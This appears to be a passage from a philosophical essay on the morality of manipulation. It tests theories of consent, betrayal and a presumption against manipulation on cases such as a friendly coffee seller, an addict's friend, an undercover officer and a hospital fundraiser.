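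The example of love is harder to answer. A man falling for a woman may pretend he just happened to be passing, hide how nervous he is and spend a fortnight learning about her favourite band. Few people would want a life without any of this. Defenders of autonomy can say that courtship isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would welcome it, but some seduction is more troubling. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly from autonomy, that some kinds of seduction are always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or anyone in desperate circumstances.

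The nervous man also differs from the seller because the woman is right about his aim. He wants her to like him because he likes her. The seller is more like a man who courts a woman for her money, and the value of romance doesn't excuse that. If that woman found out, her main complaint would probably be that he had never loved her, not that he had restricted her choices.

The addict's friend may have strengthened his autonomy by getting him off heroin. The encyclopedia discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until someone uses manipulation to stop her. One can say that the manipulation briefly undermined her autonomy but supported it overall, so it was justified, although helping her openly would have been better. The same applies to the addict if he had once decided to quit. If he had never wanted to quit, his friend was overruling him, and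 it is harder to call that supporting his autonomy.

### A plan she couldn't agree to

Onora O'Neill remarks in *Between consenting adults* (1985) that few moral criticisms strike deeper than the charge of using someone, but that people seldom agree on what this involves. O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, whose best-known discussion is *The Right to Lie* (1986), both explain using someone in terms of consent. They hold that respecting a person's autonomy requires treating her in a way she could possibly consent to.

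Suppose a man borrows £20 and promises to pay it back, knowing that he won't. The lender can agree to a loan. If she realises he won't repay it, she can still decide to give him the money. But she can't agree to the deception, because once she knows enough to agree to it, he is no longer deceiving her.

The coffee machine sale is similar. The customer agreed to buy the machine, but she couldn't have agreed to the seller's plan, because the plan included her not knowing about it. That holds even if the price was fair and the machine is perfect for her, so her lack of consent can explain why the seller acted wrongly when harm can't.

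Its weakness is that it counts too many people as wrongdoers. The addict couldn't have agreed to his friend's plan either, for the same reason. Nobody can agree to the details of her own surprise party, but it would be absurd to think her guests had wronged her.

A defender could allow that people can consent to a secret in general terms. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know which pill they are getting. Someone who loves surprises has more or less told her friends that they may plan one, but the customer never told anyone that sellers may pretend to like her. While sober, the addict may have said, "If I ever start again, do whatever it takes." That would give his friend considerable but limited authority. Greenspan illustrates such limits with Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens. If his crew used the opportunity to mutiny, they would be betraying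 him, even though he had put himself in their hands.

Without such permission, the friend's case is disputed. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against Korsgaard and O'Neill, that even a lie to an innocent and generally competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy. An example from Sunstein's own family suggests how hard this is to judge. When doctors found that his father had a brain tumour and about a year to live, his mother told his father that the tests had found nothing serious. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. She spared her husband a great deal of fear, but he lost the chance to decide how to spend his last year.

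The target's later approval can settle whether the manipulation was wrong only if the target approves of the method as well as the result. A man who has recovered from addiction may be grateful for whatever got him into the clinic, even if it was something nobody should have done to him.

### Betrayal

The customer let the seller judge whether the machine was right for her because she thought he cared. He encouraged her to rely on him and then used that reliance to make a sale, which is a betrayal whether or not the machine was right for her. Similarly, a trustee who bets a family's savings on a horse has betrayed the family even if the horse wins.

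Greenspan's account of manipulation helps explain why a fair price doesn't put this right. She thinks the wrong lies in unfair terms of social exchange, and compares it to price-fixing. The customer got a good machine for her £300, which was a fair price. But she also gave the seller her trust and stopped checking things for herself, in return for concern he was only pretending to feel, and the quality of the machine doesn't make that exchange fair.

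Betrayal is another difference between the seller and the addict's friend. The addict trusted his friend to care about what happened to him, and she did. He might still feel betrayed if he had taken her visits to mean that she, at least, wouldn't try to send him to a clinic. But his most important belief about her was true, unlike the customer's about the seller.

Manipulation can be wrong without being a betrayal. Greenspan imagines a woman with a reputation for high academic standards. Her colleagues put her in charge of a tenure committee so that a candidate's rejection will look like her decision rather than theirs. She may know exactly what they are doing, and even share their opinion of the candidate, but still resent being their puppet. The relationship would pass Baier's test of whether trust survives knowing what the other person relies on. Greenspan's broader idea of unfairness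 covers this case because the colleagues have taken more than their share of control over the woman's position.

The philosopher Sophie Gibert would see the seller's betrayal as support for a more general view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. The difficulty is showing that every wrongful case infringes a right we have independent reason to believe in. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that it matters more whether manipulation is wrong by default, and points out that Gibert takes her counterexamples from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. Nobody in those settings expects an opponent to look after them, whereas the customer expected the seller to look after her because the seller had spent a month giving her that impression.

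### Does manipulation need an excuse?

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Shlomo Cohen rejects the assumption that manipulation is wrong unless we can find an excuse for it. He argues that deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy can each make an act wrong, but that none of them occurs in every case of manipulation. He also thinks human life would go much worse without manipulation, because it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when reasoning with them would fail or make things worse.

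Cohen's everyday examples are persuasive. In one, a parent tries to get a small daughter out of her pajamas by telling her that if she can dress faster than the parent, she is truly a grown-up. In another, the parent gives a grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. It would be strange for morality to require the parent to argue with the daughter about pajamas instead, or to speak frankly to the landlord.

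Cohen's conclusion depends partly on how much he counts as manipulation. If he includes every tactical smile, most manipulation is certainly harmless. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people usually call something manipulation partly to criticize it, and that even if we use the word neutrally, we still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. This disagreement hardly matters in the seller's case. Cohen's claim that manipulation doesn't always involve deception or exploitation doesn't excuse the seller, because he did deceive his customer about why he was being kind.

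Marcia Baron takes the more moderate view that there is a presumption against manipulation, which can be overcome in two ways. Sometimes the circumstances defeat it, and the manipulation is not wrong at all. For example, a footballer who feints to the left has no moral reason to look for a more honest way past the defender. In other cases, something more important outweighs the wrong, but the wrong still counts against the manipulation.

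The addict's friend seems to be in the second position, unless he had given her permission in advance. A serious danger to his life outweighs her secrecy. Sunstein likewise accepts that it may be right to manipulate a spouse to protect her from a serious health risk. But because the wrong still counts, the friend should have used an open approach if one had any chance of working. Others had already tried that, and he had stopped answering their calls. If nobody had simply asked him to go, the happy ending would be a much weaker defence. She may also owe him the truth once he is well.

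Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) treats being manipulative as a vice on Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two extremes. The manipulative person goes too far in trying to influence others, or does it in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. Someone at the opposite extreme never offers helpful advice, or lets a drunk guest drive home because he thinks it isn't his place to interfere. A friend who noticed the addict's condition and politely said nothing for years might have this fault.

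This picks out something we care about in people that a single act doesn't show. If the addict's friend uses the same patient methods on everybody, choosing her sister's job and her neighbour's doctor, we might approve of what she did for the addict and still be wary of her. But it can't replace an account of what makes a particular act wrong. The encyclopedia objects that someone who keeps offering unwelcome rational arguments also goes too far in trying to influence others, yet isn't manipulating anyone.

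### Could there be a right against it?

In his 2025 book, Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to nudges, deepfakes, social pressure, artificial intelligence and "sludge" (making something needlessly difficult so that people won't do it). He doubts that a precise definition can capture our ordinary concept of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right, as long as it picks out the forms that governments can properly regulate.

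The coffee seller never made a false statement, but that alone wouldn't clear him of wrongdoing, because Sunstein too thinks people can deceive without lying. One of Sunstein's examples is a homeowner who tells a naïve buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need many repairs in the next six months.

But the two cases differ in how easily they can be proved. A surveyor can establish the condition of the roof, whereas the seller's customer was wrong about why he asked after her mother, and a sincere seller might have asked in the same words. A court that judged by the friendly messages alone would either punish honest sellers or let careful manipulators go. So even if the customer has a moral right that covers her case, it would be hard to turn all of it into a legal right.

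Parts of this judgment look easier. If a company's training manual tells staff to pose as a customer's friend for a week before mentioning a product, the aim is in writing. Requiring advisers to disclose their commission would also help, because an inspector can check whether they did so without working out what they felt.

### An officer, a fundraiser and a colleague

An undercover officer spends six months drinking with a member of a gang that robs jewellers. The man comes to think of the officer as a friend and tells him where the gang keeps its guns. The officer befriended him to get this information and hid that aim, so he manipulated the man and thoroughly betrayed his trust.

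The presumption against manipulation doesn't apply in football, where players have agreed to play and know who is on the other team. Robbers know that the police go undercover, but they haven't agreed to be deceived and don't know who the officers are. The danger of armed robbery is a more plausible justification for the betrayal than the robbers' knowledge, but it requires the officer to have some reason to think that ordinary police work would fail. Greenspan similarly says that a suspect may have no reasonable complaint about a "good cop/bad cop" interrogation if he has shown that straightforward persuasion won't work on him, but can resent it if he has given no such sign.

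The officer's authority comes from the public, not from the people he deceives. Greenspan leaves open how far this authority extends. It seems weakest when the target isn't a suspect. If the officer befriends the robber's sister to meet her brother, he deceives someone who has done nothing to deserve it. Recovering the guns might conceivably justify that too, but it would take a much stronger case, and pointing to her brother's crimes wouldn't answer her complaint.

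A fundraiser for a children's hospital rings a widower every Sunday, asks about his garden and remembers his grandchildren's names. After a year the widower writes a £50,000 gift to the hospital into his will. The fundraiser earns no commission, and the money will do a lot of good.

The good cause is a weaker justification here than stopping armed robbery is for the officer, because the widower isn't endangering anyone and is free to leave his money to whomever he likes. Sunstein writes that liars and deceivers are often thieves, who try to take people's money, time or sympathy without their consent. Stealing for a hospital is still stealing, though it is better than stealing for oneself. Cohen points out that charity appeals with heart-rending photographs also play on people's feelings. But someone who opens one of these appeals doesn't think the charity has become a friend.

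So much depends on what the widower thinks the Sunday calls are. If he knows they are part of the fundraiser's job and enjoys them anyway, leaving the money may be an informed choice. If he believes he has found a friend, and the fundraiser would stop calling if he learned there was no money, then the fundraiser has done what the coffee seller did, but to a lonelier person and for much more money. It would be worse still if the widower asked how much he could afford to leave and the fundraiser answered as if he were a disinterested friend.

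The last case is a woman who is kind to a colleague partly because she hopes for promotion. She covers his shifts and helps him with his reports. She likes him, and she also knows that the managers ask him what he thinks of people.

Her kindness can be real even if she also hopes for a promotion. If she would have helped him anyway, he is right to believe that she helps because she likes him. If she would have ignored him without the prospect of promotion, his belief is false and her case is close to the seller's. Often both motives are needed. She may like him enough to cover a shift now and then, but not enough to give up three weekends without hoping for the promotion. His belief is then partly true, but he is likely to overestimate how much she would do for him just because she likes him.

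Whether she wrongs him also depends on what he does because of that belief. If he tells the managers that she is helpful and good at her job, he is reporting what he has seen, and her reasons hardly matter. But suppose he asks her whether he should apply for a senior post that she secretly wants herself. He is then relying on her to put his interests first, or at least not to work against them. She honours that trust if she truthfully tells him he would be good at the job, and betrays it if she talks him out of applying. Her past kindness, though sincere, doesn't change that, and it may make the betrayal worse because it is the reason he asked her.

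A person may not know which of her motives is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Leturc and Bonnet's definition can't cover Joan, because on their view people always know what they are deliberately doing. But Baron thinks someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do something while being reckless about how she does it, even if she isn't aware of having that aim.

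On Baron's view, the woman can't excuse herself just by saying she never thought about her motives, but she doesn't need to sort them all out before she covers a shift. When the man asks about the senior post, she can tell him that she wants it too and that he should ask someone else.
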